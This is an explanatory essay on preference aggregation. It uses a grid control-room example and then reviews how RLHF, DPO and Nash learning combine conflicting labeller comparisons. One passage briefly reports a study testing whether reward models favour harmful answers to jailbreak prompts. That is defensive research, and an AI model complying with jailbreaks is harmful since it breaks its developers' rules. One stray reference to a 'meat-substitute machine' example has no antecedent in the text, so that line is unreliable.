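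For example, under the utilities in the first section, Anna ranks switching first, then redispatch, then curtailment. Bram's order is redispatch, switching, curtailment, and Carla's is curtailment, redispatch, switching. Suppose the assistant picks the remedy that beats both others in majority votes or, if there isn't one, the cheapest remedy, which is switching. If everyone votes honestly, redispatch beats each of the others by two to one.

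Anna would rather have switching, so she falsely claims to rank redispatch last. Now curtailment beats redispatch, redispatch still beats switching, and switching still beats curtailment. This is a cycle, so the assistant falls back on the cheapest remedy, which is switching.

Anna's answer has also misled the assistant. It now has a record that she would rather cut a factory's power than pay a generator, and it may act on that record when the substation is out of service. The methods for inferring preferences in the previous section cannot correct for this unless their choice model covers strategic behaviour. Operators who know that an assistant learns from the control-room log have a reason to consider how their choices will affect its future recommendations, as well as the current overload.

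To lie successfully, a person must know roughly what the others will say and how to exploit it. Under some voting rules, finding the best lie takes so much computation that the rules are hard to manipulate in practice. That offers little protection in a control room, where colleagues know each other's habits and, with only three remedies to compare, anyone could find the best lie on paper.

For some questions, the assistant can combine people's answers in a way that gives no one a reason to lie. Suppose it asks how heavily it may load the grid, as a percentage of what the N-1 standard allows. Anna wants 120%, Bram 110% and Carla 100%, and each prefers a limit closer to their own number. If the assistant uses the average, 110%, Anna can raise the limit to her preferred 120% by claiming to want 150%. If it uses the median, which is also 110%, her exaggeration changes nothing because Bram's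 number is still in the middle.

### Disagreements along one dimension

The median works here because the operators' preferences are "single-peaked". This means we can arrange the options along a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes other options less the further they are from it on either side. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top.

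The operators' original preferences are single-peaked if we arrange the remedies by blackout risk, from switching to curtailment. Anna's and Carla's favourites are at opposite ends and Bram's favourite, redispatch, is in the middle, so redispatch wins.

Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the preferences that formed a cycle do not fit any such line. With three options on a line, nobody with a single-peaked preference can rank the middle one last, but in the cycle each remedy is somebody's last choice.

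Discussion may make preferences single-peaked by getting people to agree on what the choice is about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, results from deliberative opinion polls, which record people's preferences before and after a group discussion, are consistent with this effect. Operators who agreed that blackout risk was the main issue could still disagree about how much risk to accept, and majority voting would settle that disagreement.

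However, the remedies also differ in other ways. Bram may rank switching last because the equipment is worn, while Carla may rank redispatch last because outside companies are slow to respond. They may both be right, and more discussion won't necessarily reduce their disagreement to one dimension. Even when it does, the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. In the original example, redispatch would still win even if Carla thought only curtailment could keep a hospital supplied.

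### Adding up utilities

Utilities contain information about strength of preference that rankings leave out. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, showed how a group could use them. His theorem, in a common version, assumes that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and that the group's do too. It also assumes that the group is indifferent whenever everyone is, and prefers one lottery to another if somebody does and nobody prefers the reverse. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum,

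W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃,

with positive weights, apart from a constant that affects no decision.

To see why, suppose two lotteries give every operator the same expected utility. Every operator is then indifferent between them, so the group must be too. *W* can therefore depend only on the three operators' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each operator's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries would give them, and *W* must likewise be the average of its two values. With a biased coin, these averages are weighted by the coin's probabilities. Only a weighted sum of the operators' expected utilities, plus a constant, meets this condition for every coin.

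The theorem does not determine the weights, and Carla's choices fit any scale for her utilities, as the first section showed. The table shows what happens if the assistant adds the operators' expected utilities. Anna's and Bram's utilities always run from 0 to 100, and only Carla's scale changes.

| Scale for Carla's utilities | Switching | Redispatch | Curtailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | **285.0** | 283.7 | 238.6 |
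| 0 to 200 | 380.0 | **382.2** | 337.1 |
| 0 to 200,000 | 190,190 | 197,242 | **197,283** |

Switching wins if the top of Carla's scale is below about 138, redispatch wins between about 138 and about 105,000, and curtailment wins above that. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person prefers the options doesn't remove Arrow's impossibility unless we can also compare utilities between people.

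One proposal is to score each person's worst outcome 0 and their best 100. This assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. On that scale, Carla dreads blackouts so much that she looks almost indifferent to everything else, with a utility of 99.5 for paying the generator and 98.6 for cutting the factory's power. The scale also depends on which outcomes are on the list. If the assistant added a nationwide blackout to the list, even one that none of the remedies could cause, the differences between the other outcomes would shrink most for whoever dreaded it most, and the recommendation could change.

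Harsanyi had a different argument for equal weights. He imagined someone who chooses for a group and has an equal chance of ending up as any of its members. A rational person in that position would maximise the average utility. The essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that equal weights need this extra argument or a separate assumption, because the theorem itself allows some people to count for more than others. But the argument only works if the person choosing already knows whether a blackout is worse for Carla than for Anna. Harsanyi concluded that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much factual information about people is available.

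Many economists reject comparisons of this kind. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, drawing on an older idea that the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice could serve as a common unit. This might work for questions about happiness, but Carla's view of blackouts is largely a professional judgement, and a blackout may upset her no more than it upsets Anna.

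The choice of principle matters as much as the choice of scale. If we take the numbers in the first section at face value, redispatch has the highest total utility. A rule that favours the worst-off person, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, would choose curtailment, because that person's expected utility is 70 under curtailment, compared with 69.1 under redispatch and −5 under switching.

Grades such as "good" and "poor" might seem to avoid the problem of scale. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed giving each option the median of its grades, a method that satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover grading. Here is how the operators might grade the remedies in line with their original rankings:

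| | Anna | Bram | Carla | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | good | good | terrible | **good** |
| Redispatch | acceptable | excellent | acceptable | acceptable |
| Curtailment | poor | poor | good | poor |

Switching wins, although both Bram and Carla prefer redispatch. Whether this is sensible depends on the operators meaning the same thing by "good". Hoang (2020) raises this difficulty for numerical scores in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, since a 5 from one person may not mean the same as a 5 from another. If people may grade by very different standards, grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies again.

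### Disagreements about probabilities

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. To see what can go wrong when they don't, suppose Anna is responsible for the repair crews in the north and Bram for those in the south. If they switch the substation, a strong wind will let the northern crews go home early but keep the southern crews out all night, and a weak wind will do the reverse. If they use redispatch instead, all the crews will work an ordinary shift.

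| | Anna's utility | Bram's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, strong wind | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switching, weak wind | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Redispatch | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Anna thinks a strong wind is 80% likely and Bram thinks it is 20% likely, so switching has an expected utility of 80 for each of them. Both prefer it to redispatch. But the average of their utilities for switching is 50 whether or not the wind is strong, and the average for redispatch is 60. An assistant that averages their utilities will therefore recommend redispatch, whatever probability it assigns to a strong wind, even though both of them prefer switching.

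The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same problem with two men who agree to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their agreement, which philosophers call spurious unanimity, is a poor reason to think the duel is a good idea.

In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser considered methods that combine people's probabilities and utilities separately and keep any probabilities that everyone agrees on. They proved that no such method can always respect unanimous preferences between actions unless it makes one person a dictator. Combining probabilities and utilities together doesn't solve the problem. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that if people's beliefs and values both differ enough, a group that maximises expected utility and respects unanimous preferences has to adopt the preferences of one member.

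The best response is probably to stop treating unanimity as decisive when it depends on conflicting beliefs. If the assistant's wind forecasts are better than Anna's and Bram's, it could use its own forecasts and take only their utilities from them. It would then sometimes recommend an action that everyone opposes, and it should show them the forecast that led to it.

When people disagree only about a fact, voting can be a good way to find the answer. If three operators each have an independent 80% chance of correctly judging which remedy is safer, a majority will be right 89.6% of the time. The advantage disappears if all three rely on the same faulty forecast. To know when voting applies, the assistant has to separate people's beliefs from their values, and it often cannot do that from a log of choices, even for one person.

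### Accepting a fair procedure

Perhaps a group needs only a fair way to decide, whether or not the result is optimal. Gabriel (2020) argues for this approach to AI as a whole in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Gabriel reasons that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone by evidence and reason, so building that theory into a powerful AI would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel suggests looking instead for principles that people with different moral views could regard as fair, and considers three ways to find them.

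An obvious starting point is what people already agree on, such as basic human rights. Rights not to suffer harm have wide support but give limited guidance. Adding rights to goods such as health care gives more guidance but loses some of that support. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including justice and fairness. But people who endorse fairness may disagree about whether it applies only to how a system makes decisions or also to who benefits from them.

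Another option is to ask what principles people would choose if they did not know who they would be. Rawls called this thought experiment the veil of ignorance and used it to argue for giving priority to the worst-off. Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of being anyone and concluded that people would choose to maximise average utility. For the utilities in the first section, one of these principles favours curtailment and the other favours redispatch, so the thought experiment doesn't settle what the assistant should do.

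People can also discuss the principles and vote on them. This gives the result a legitimacy that a philosopher's argument lacks, but Gabriel acknowledges that the paradoxes of voting may return when people choose the rules.

A control room could pick one of the three operators at random and follow that person's first choice. This treats the operators equally, and none of them can gain by lying. But it would handle identical overloads differently from one evening to the next, and it would be hard to justify to a district that lost power as a result. Letting the senior operator on duty decide is more predictable and makes somebody accountable, but it also makes that operator a dictator in Arrow's sense for the length of the shift.

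A fair procedure can still produce bad decisions, and its decisions need not maximise any utility function. Someone who defends an AI system because its procedure is fair has therefore given up the claim that it pursues the group's one true objective. That seems reasonable if the procedure also rules out the worst options. Hoang similarly recommends aiming for scores that are good enough to avoid catastrophic outcomes, rather than an ideal account of what people want.

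### Whose preferences count

So far, only the three operators' preferences have counted, although the factory would lose half a shift and other customers would lose power in a blackout. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues the goals of whoever runs it, and social alignment if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone the system affects.

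They illustrate the difference with a man who builds a recommendation system to maximise the time people spend on a social network. The system also increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, the system has failed to serve his goals. If he knows about it and doesn't care, the system serves his goals but harms other people. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, an effect on others who have neither agreed to it nor been compensated for it.

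Including more people can change the answer. On the evening when the operators' majorities formed a cycle, adding the factory's manager and a resident who fears blackouts would have broken it. The manager ranks redispatch first, then switching, then curtailment. The resident ranks curtailment first, then redispatch, then switching. With their votes, redispatch beats each of the other remedies by three to two. A different pair of newcomers could have left the cycle in place or made another remedy win.

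Equal votes may not be fair here either, because the manager has far more to lose from curtailment than Bram does. In a choice between two options, total utility is highest when each person's vote is weighted in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. But measuring those stakes on a common scale requires the same comparisons between people that Harsanyi's weights require.

If operators already consider customers' interests as part of their job, adding customers' votes would count those interests twice. This objection depends on operators judging those interests correctly. Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfect altruist who misjudges what society wants effectively becomes a dictator.

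They propose that AI systems follow the preferences on which everyone or nearly everyone agrees. They don't expect society to agree on a complete ranking, and they expect agreement to shrink as groups grow. All five people in the example might agree that any remedy is better than ignoring the overload, but that agreement wouldn't determine which remedy the assistant should use.

Lowering the required level of agreement would settle more questions, but it can bring back cycles. Each preference in the operators' cycle had the support of two-thirds of the group. If every preference in a cycle of three had the support of more than two-thirds, at least one person would have to hold all three, which nobody with a transitive ranking can do. By the same argument, ruling out cycles of up to ten options requires support above 90%. The threshold for "nearly universal" agreement therefore has to rise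 with the number of options the assistant compares.

Where preferences conflict, Korinek and Balwit look to laws, taxes and social norms, some of which could apply directly to AI systems. On the power grid, for example, the N-1 standard already protects customers whatever an individual operator prefers, and paying a generator for redispatch makes its losses a cost to the grid company. But if no one has to compensate the factory, an assistant that minimises the grid company's costs will ignore the half shift of production the factory loses.

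## What AI training learns from pooled human comparisons

Developers of language models face the control-room assistant's problem with thousands of labellers instead of three operators. Most developers never choose a rule for combining preferences. They fit one reward function to everyone's pooled comparisons, and the fitting procedure determines how much each labeller's opinion counts.

### From comparisons to a reward model

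The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single score. Finally, they train the original model to produce answers that score highly. Developers now also train models on tasks with checkable answers, but they still use RLHF and related methods for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

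The reward model gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that the probability of a labeller choosing X over Y is

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(X) − r(Y)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the noisy-choice formula for two options with β set to 1. An answer has a 50% probability of being chosen when the two scores are equal, 73% when its score is higher by 1, and 95% when its score is higher by 3. The training loss for each comparison is −ln P(chosen over rejected), so training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

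The formula describes one person who makes random errors, but developers apply it to a pool of people who may want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose answer X leaves the grant out and answer Y explains it, with these made-up utilities:

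| | Share of labellers | Utility of X | Utility of Y | How often they choose X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-off students | 60% | 3 | 0 | 95.3% |
| Low-income students | 40% | 0 | 10 | 0.005% |
| Whole pool | 100% | 1.8 on average | 4.0 on average | 57.2% |

Y's average utility is 2.2 higher than X's, but labellers choose X 57% of the time, so the reward model scores X higher by ln(0.572 / 0.428) = 0.29. The strength of the low-income students' preference has little effect on this result, because a utility gap of 3 already makes someone choose their favourite 95% of the time, and a gap of 10 raises that only to just under 100%.

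More data would not correct the error. The average loss per comparison is about 0.68 when X's score leads by 0.29, but it would double to 1.36 if the scores matched the true average utilities, so training moves the reward model away from those averages.

### Training the language model on the result

Developers usually don't let the language model chase the reward without limit. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this step. The penalty is a number λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best policy is then

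π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / λ),

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving answer *y*.

If the reference model gives X and Y equally often and λ is 1, the trained model gives X 57% of the time. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.1, it gives X 95% of the time, even though X has only a small lead among labellers. A model trained on the true average utilities would give Y 90% of the time with λ = 1 and almost always with λ = 0.1.

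Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) explains that the formula above can be rearranged to give r(y) = λ ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)), plus a constant. Developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjust the language model itself until it predicts the labellers' choices. DPO is simpler to run, but it still assumes that one reward explains everybody's choices, and it too would learn to favour X.

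### An unchosen voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data, a reward model trained this way ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means the average probability that a labeller prefers the answer to another one from the pool. Developers who fit a single reward are therefore using the Borda voting rule, whether or not they intended to.

The election gives the same ranking as average utility if labellers' disagreements look like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. The rankings differ when one answer matters enormously to a minority, as the grant does. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that they can differ even if a majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair.

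Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A rule that mostly counts how many people prefer each option protects against this. Developers who want that protection should choose the rule deliberately, since it also removes the protection that low-income students needed.

A Borda count also depends on which answers are in the pool and how often they appear. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups of users:

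| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Answer 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Answer 2 has the highest average and wins the election when answer 3 makes up 2% of the pool. If answer 3's share rises to 4%, answer 1 wins because it beats answer 3 more often than answer 2 does, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Again, more data would not help.

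The rule can also favour answers that nobody likes much. Suppose a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. In Shirali and colleagues' version of this example, long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33 and medium ones have 1. Medium summaries still rank first because they win 50.3% of their comparisons against each alternative.

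To see how common this sensitivity might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated different groups' rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. The options were survey responses rather than chatbot answers, and the estimates relied on an assumed choice model, but the results show that the problem can arise with patterns of disagreement found in real populations.

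Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a Borda election also gives labellers a reason to lie, just as the operators' vote gave Anna one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes an alternative, the "Median-of-MLEs", that is approximately proof against such lying. It uses a median, much as the operators did when they set the loading limit.

### How much utility the pool can lose

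Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the highest average utility any policy could achieve with the average utility of the policy a method produces. They define the method's distortion as the largest ratio of the first to the second over all possible populations. In the college example, the ratio is 4.0 / 1.8, or about 2.2.

They put all utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and let β describe how reliably people choose the option they prefer. On that scale, the college example has β = 10. If each labeller makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

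(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Without a KL penalty, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number and, for large β, at least about β.

| β | Distortion no method can rule out | Upper bound for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably because, as with Anna's choices, the errors show how strong a preference is.

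Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose utilities again range from 0 to 10, and 32% of labellers value one special answer at 10 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 68% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 1. The average utility of the special answer is 3.2, against 0.68 for each of the others. But the two groups' votes cancel out, so every pair of answers splits the pool 50–50. A method that uses only the comparisons cannot tell which answer is special, so with many answers it will almost certainly fail to choose it.

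The penalty for moving away from the reference model can make RLHF much worse. In an example based on Gölz and colleagues' proof, almost everyone values answer C at 10, A at 1 and B at 0, but one person in 5,000 values B at 10 and the others at 0. C beats both A and B nearly every time, but B beats C slightly more often than A does because the few people who value B strongly prefer it to C. If almost every comparison involves C, the reward model will therefore score B above A. If the reference model also hardly ever gives C, and the penalty prevents the trained model from learning to give it, training will favor B over A, even though B's average utility is about 1/500 of A's.

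This case is extreme because it requires C to appear in all but a tiny fraction of the comparisons and labellers to compare answers that the model would rarely give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the model's own answers. They also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting the same formula to users' votes. Its top model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which can affect the ranking.

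### What information about labellers buys

The college data also fit a different population, in which every labeller prefers X by 0.29 and X does have the higher average utility. Shirali and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons which answers have the highest average utility. They then asked how much a developer would need to know about the labellers.

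Shirali and colleagues first had to choose a rule for combining people's utilities. Choices don't reveal where a person's utility scale starts, so adding 5 to all of the low-income students' utilities would leave their choices the same. But it would change which option wins under a rule that maximises the utility of the worse-off group. X and Y tie under that rule with the original numbers, X wins if we add 5 for the low-income students, and Y wins if we add 5 for the well-off ones. Shirali and colleagues prove that only a weighted sum avoids this problem, and they choose equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification.

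A weighted sum of people's utilities still needs a common scale, as Harsanyi's did. The Bradley–Terry formula provides one by measuring each person's utilities relative to the size of their own random errors. This is convenient but hard to defend, because a careful labeller, who makes smaller errors, will count for more in the average than a tired one.

Like self-agreement rates, pairs of comparisons from the same person can reveal hidden disagreement between people. If errors are independent, 54% of labellers in the college example would choose X twice, compared with 33% if everyone preferred X by 0.29. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much preferences vary and to correct DPO for that variation. The correction is an approximation that works best when disagreement is modest. With the true utilities in the college example, it would give an impossible 156% probability of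 labellers choosing X.

Suppose each member of a panel of three well-off students and two low-income ones judges every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds of a unanimous vote for Y rather than a unanimous vote for X are exp(10 + 10 − 3 − 3 − 3) = exp(11). Dividing the exponent by five, the number of panellists, gives 2.2, which is the gap in average utility. A method that learns only from unanimous votes is therefore statistically consistent, meaning that it will find the right answer given enough data.

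But this panel would reach a unanimous verdict only about once in 9,400 attempts, and the method discards all the others. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types of user, any method that trains the language model directly has to discard the disagreements if it is to be consistent, meaning certain to reach the right answer.

Training a separate reward model for each type of user avoids the conflict. The developer averages the models' scores, relabels the comparisons with the averages and trains on the new labels. This uses all the data but requires training and storing several models. Someone also has to define the types, and the developer has to know each labeller's type.

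Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The learned reward agreed with the true average in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for the standard method. For DPO, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. However, they resampled the simulated votes for each pair until all three types agreed. A project using human labellers would have to pay them for every failed attempt, making the gains far more expensive.

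### Testing whether any reward can fit

A developer can check whether a single reward could explain the pooled comparisons at all. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, convert each pooled probability *p* into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of A over B equal r(A) − r(B). Going round any three answers, the differences must cancel:

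(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

If the log-odds don't add up to zero, no reward fits all three comparisons exactly. Suppose two-thirds of labellers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, as in Condorcet's paradox. Each comparison has log-odds of ln 2, so the sum is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08.

The test also detects milder conflicts. If 90% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and 90% prefer A to C, the majorities are consistent, but the sum is ln 9 + ln 9 − ln 9, or about 2.2. A reward would fit only if 98.8% preferred A to C. Even when preferences pass the test, the fitted reward can be wrong. The college example passes automatically because it has only two answers, but its fitted reward still favours the wrong one.

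Dong and colleagues used the test to ask how much detail a reward model should notice. A reward model doesn't score text directly. It first converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and answers with the same embedding get the same score. This creates two sources of error:

- **Embedding loss.** A coarse embedding treats different answers as identical. If it can't distinguish A from C, the model has to predict a 50–50 split, although two-thirds of labellers prefer C.
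- **Agreement cost.** A detailed embedding distinguishes all three answers but thereby exposes the cycle, which no set of scores can fit.

Dong and colleagues measured both errors on simulated data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues. As embeddings became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They also showed that training the embedding and the scores together, as developers usually do, is not guaranteed to find that level.

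A reward model with a detailed embedding can in principle fit at least as well as a coarser one, because it can always give two answers the same score. The rise in total error presumably comes from how the rewards were fitted or restricted. The safer conclusion is that a larger reward model can't remove errors caused by conflicts between labellers.

### Keeping the objectives separate

One response is to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to do this, with a wide range when labellers disagree. They used a dataset from Anthropic in which labellers chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless answer in the other half. The models weren't told which comparisons were which. The researchers tested whether the models scored harmful answers above harmless ones when the prompt was a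 "jailbreak", which is designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Identified the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
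| Both, range of scores, judged near the bottom | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer pessimistically, by the score at the lowest 1% of its range. Judging by the average of the range did worse than using a single score. Pessimism suits a case where one objective is safety, but it doesn't settle ordinary disagreements. In the college example, the lowest utility is 0 for both X and Y, so pessimism can't choose between them. A developer also has to decide how pessimistic to be, and a very pessimistic rule gives small minorities nearly a veto.

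If the developer knows who gave each answer, the objectives can stay separate throughout training. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots with several "teachers" who wanted different things. In one task, one teacher preferred fast running and another slow, energy-efficient movement. LEMUR alternates between two steps. In the first, the teachers compare short clips of behaviour, and LEMUR fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers. In the second, it trains a set of policies, six in the main tests, each weighting the teachers' rewards differently.

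In all four test environments, LEMUR performed closest to a version that was given the teachers' true rewards. Two alternatives, pooling all the comparisons into one reward model and averaging the separate rewards, produced almost no progress, probably because rewards for speed and slowness largely cancel out. LEMUR still worked reasonably well when 15% of the answers were wrong, and it learned adequate policies from 260 comparisons per teacher instead of the usual 3,900. The teachers in these tests were programs, but in a small test with people, two of the researchers acted as teachers and made 200 comparisons each, which took them under half an hour.

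The comparison with averaging somewhat overstates LEMUR's advantage. Adikari and colleagues scored LEMUR for each teacher using the policy in its set that served that teacher best, so the fast-running teacher and the slow-running teacher could each get a different policy. An averaging method had only one policy for both. LEMUR shows stakeholders the available compromises, but if they share one robot, they still have to agree on which compromise to use.

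*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) addresses conflicts within one person. An expert comparing two options can answer that they are equally good or that they are incomparable, whereas the operators of the meat-substitute machine had to use one answer for both. In the paper's model, an expert is more likely to say "incomparable" when one option is much better on one objective, such as speed, and much worse on another, such as safety. The model learns a reward with a separate number for each objective.

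Learning multiple objectives keeps information that other methods discard, but it makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues proved that with two or more objectives, no model with the properties they require has a convex loss, so training can get stuck on a solution that isn't the best one. The designer must also specify the number of objectives in advance. The result is again a set of policies, none of which is better than another on every objective, and the expert's answers don't determine which one to use.

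### Learning without a reward

Another approach gives up scores entirely. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts with a preference model that compares two answers directly. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines the model's output as the probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers one answer to the other. Training then looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium because, if two players both use it, neither can do better by switching.

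This method can represent cycles because it never converts preferences into scores, an advantage that *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out. In the two-thirds cycle above, the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. It then wins (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 50% of comparisons against any one answer, so no policy beats it.

Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per labeller. In the worst case with β = 10, Nash learning loses a factor of 5, while RLHF without a penalty can lose a factor of 25. The guarantee holds regardless of how often each pair appears in the data or which reference model is used, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) confirms that it still holds with the KL penalty. In the three-answer example with groups A and B, Nash learning would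 choose answer 2, which has the highest average, regardless of answer 3's share of the pool.

But the Nash policy can't recover information missing from the comparisons. In the college example, X beats Y 57% of the time, so the policy always gives X. It also chooses the medium-length summaries, which narrowly beat both alternatives. The worst-case guarantee limits these errors but doesn't prevent them.

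*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the method also has to pick at random when no answer is preferred by a majority over each of the others. Some variety is welcome when a chatbot suggests a poem, but two people who ask the same question about medicine or the power grid could get opposite answers. Neither the labellers' comparisons nor the method determines whether that is acceptable.

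### Different answers for different people

All these methods select one policy for everyone, but a chatbot often has some information about the person it is talking to. If the college assistant gives X to the well-off students and Y to the low-income ones, the average utility is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8, compared with 4.0 for the best single answer.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended Nash learning to users who belong to several groups. Training a separate policy for each group is easy if nobody belongs to more than one, but a low-income student may also be a parent and live in a rural area. With 20 overlapping groups, there could be over a million combinations, too many to train a policy for each. Their algorithm instead trains one policy that takes all of a user's groups into account. It learns from one comparison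 per user, and the amount of data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups.

The algorithm gives every group at once the same guarantee that ordinary Nash learning gives the population as a whole. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the reference model's limits allow it, that group's distortion approaches 1, so almost nothing is lost. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08 with this algorithm and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. The researchers simulated each person's single comparison from some of the ratings and measured the results with others.

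The developer still has to choose the groups. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the algorithm can't guarantee more than ordinary Nash learning does, and people who disagree within a group still share its losses. Personal models go further and infer each user's preferences from a few of their choices. This has the same problems as inferring a utility function from one person, with much less data than a control-room log would provide.

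Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better than personalised ones where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Personalisation is also possible only if people can have different outcomes. A chatbot can tell one student about a grant and leave it out for another, but an overloaded power line gets the same remedy whether Anna, Bram or Carla is on duty, and that remedy affects everyone connected to the line.

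## Designing a utility function with experts

A control room has to choose one remedy for an overloaded line, even if nobody can recover the operators' true utility functions or find a neutral way to merge them. The grid company could instead ask Anna, Bram and Carla to help write a function that works well enough for this one job.

### The case for good enough

A control room's task is limited. Engineers know which remedies are available and what each one mainly affects, so the function only has to rank a few plans sensibly, and an operator can still reject its recommendation. Writing the function down also makes its trade-offs visible. If it recommends cutting off the factory too readily, people can find the weight that causes this and debate it. That is much harder when a neural network has learned the trade-off from thousands of comparisons.

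In *How to Use Multiattribute Utility Measurement for Social Decisionmaking*, Edwards (1977) observed that opponents in a policy dispute often agree about which goals matter but not about how much weight each should get. They then fight over the same weights in every new decision, which does society great harm. Edwards proposed spelling out each side's values so that everyone could see how much they differ.

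In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) apply the idea to AI safety. They doubt that anyone can indisputably reduce human values to one function, because people value several things for their own sake. But an AI still has to act when those values conflict. Adding up the objectives seems too crude to them, and a detailed statistical model of human values might need an impractical amount of data. They suggest instead that designers fix the general shape of the function, such as a steep penalty for violating a safety objective, and leave the details to learning.

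Experts may also have no complete objective to recover. In *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation*, Dutta, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) point out that experts often start a complex project, such as a large computer program, with only a rough goal and discover what they want as they see drafts. Dutta and colleagues therefore want the expert and the AI to build the objective together while they work on the solution.

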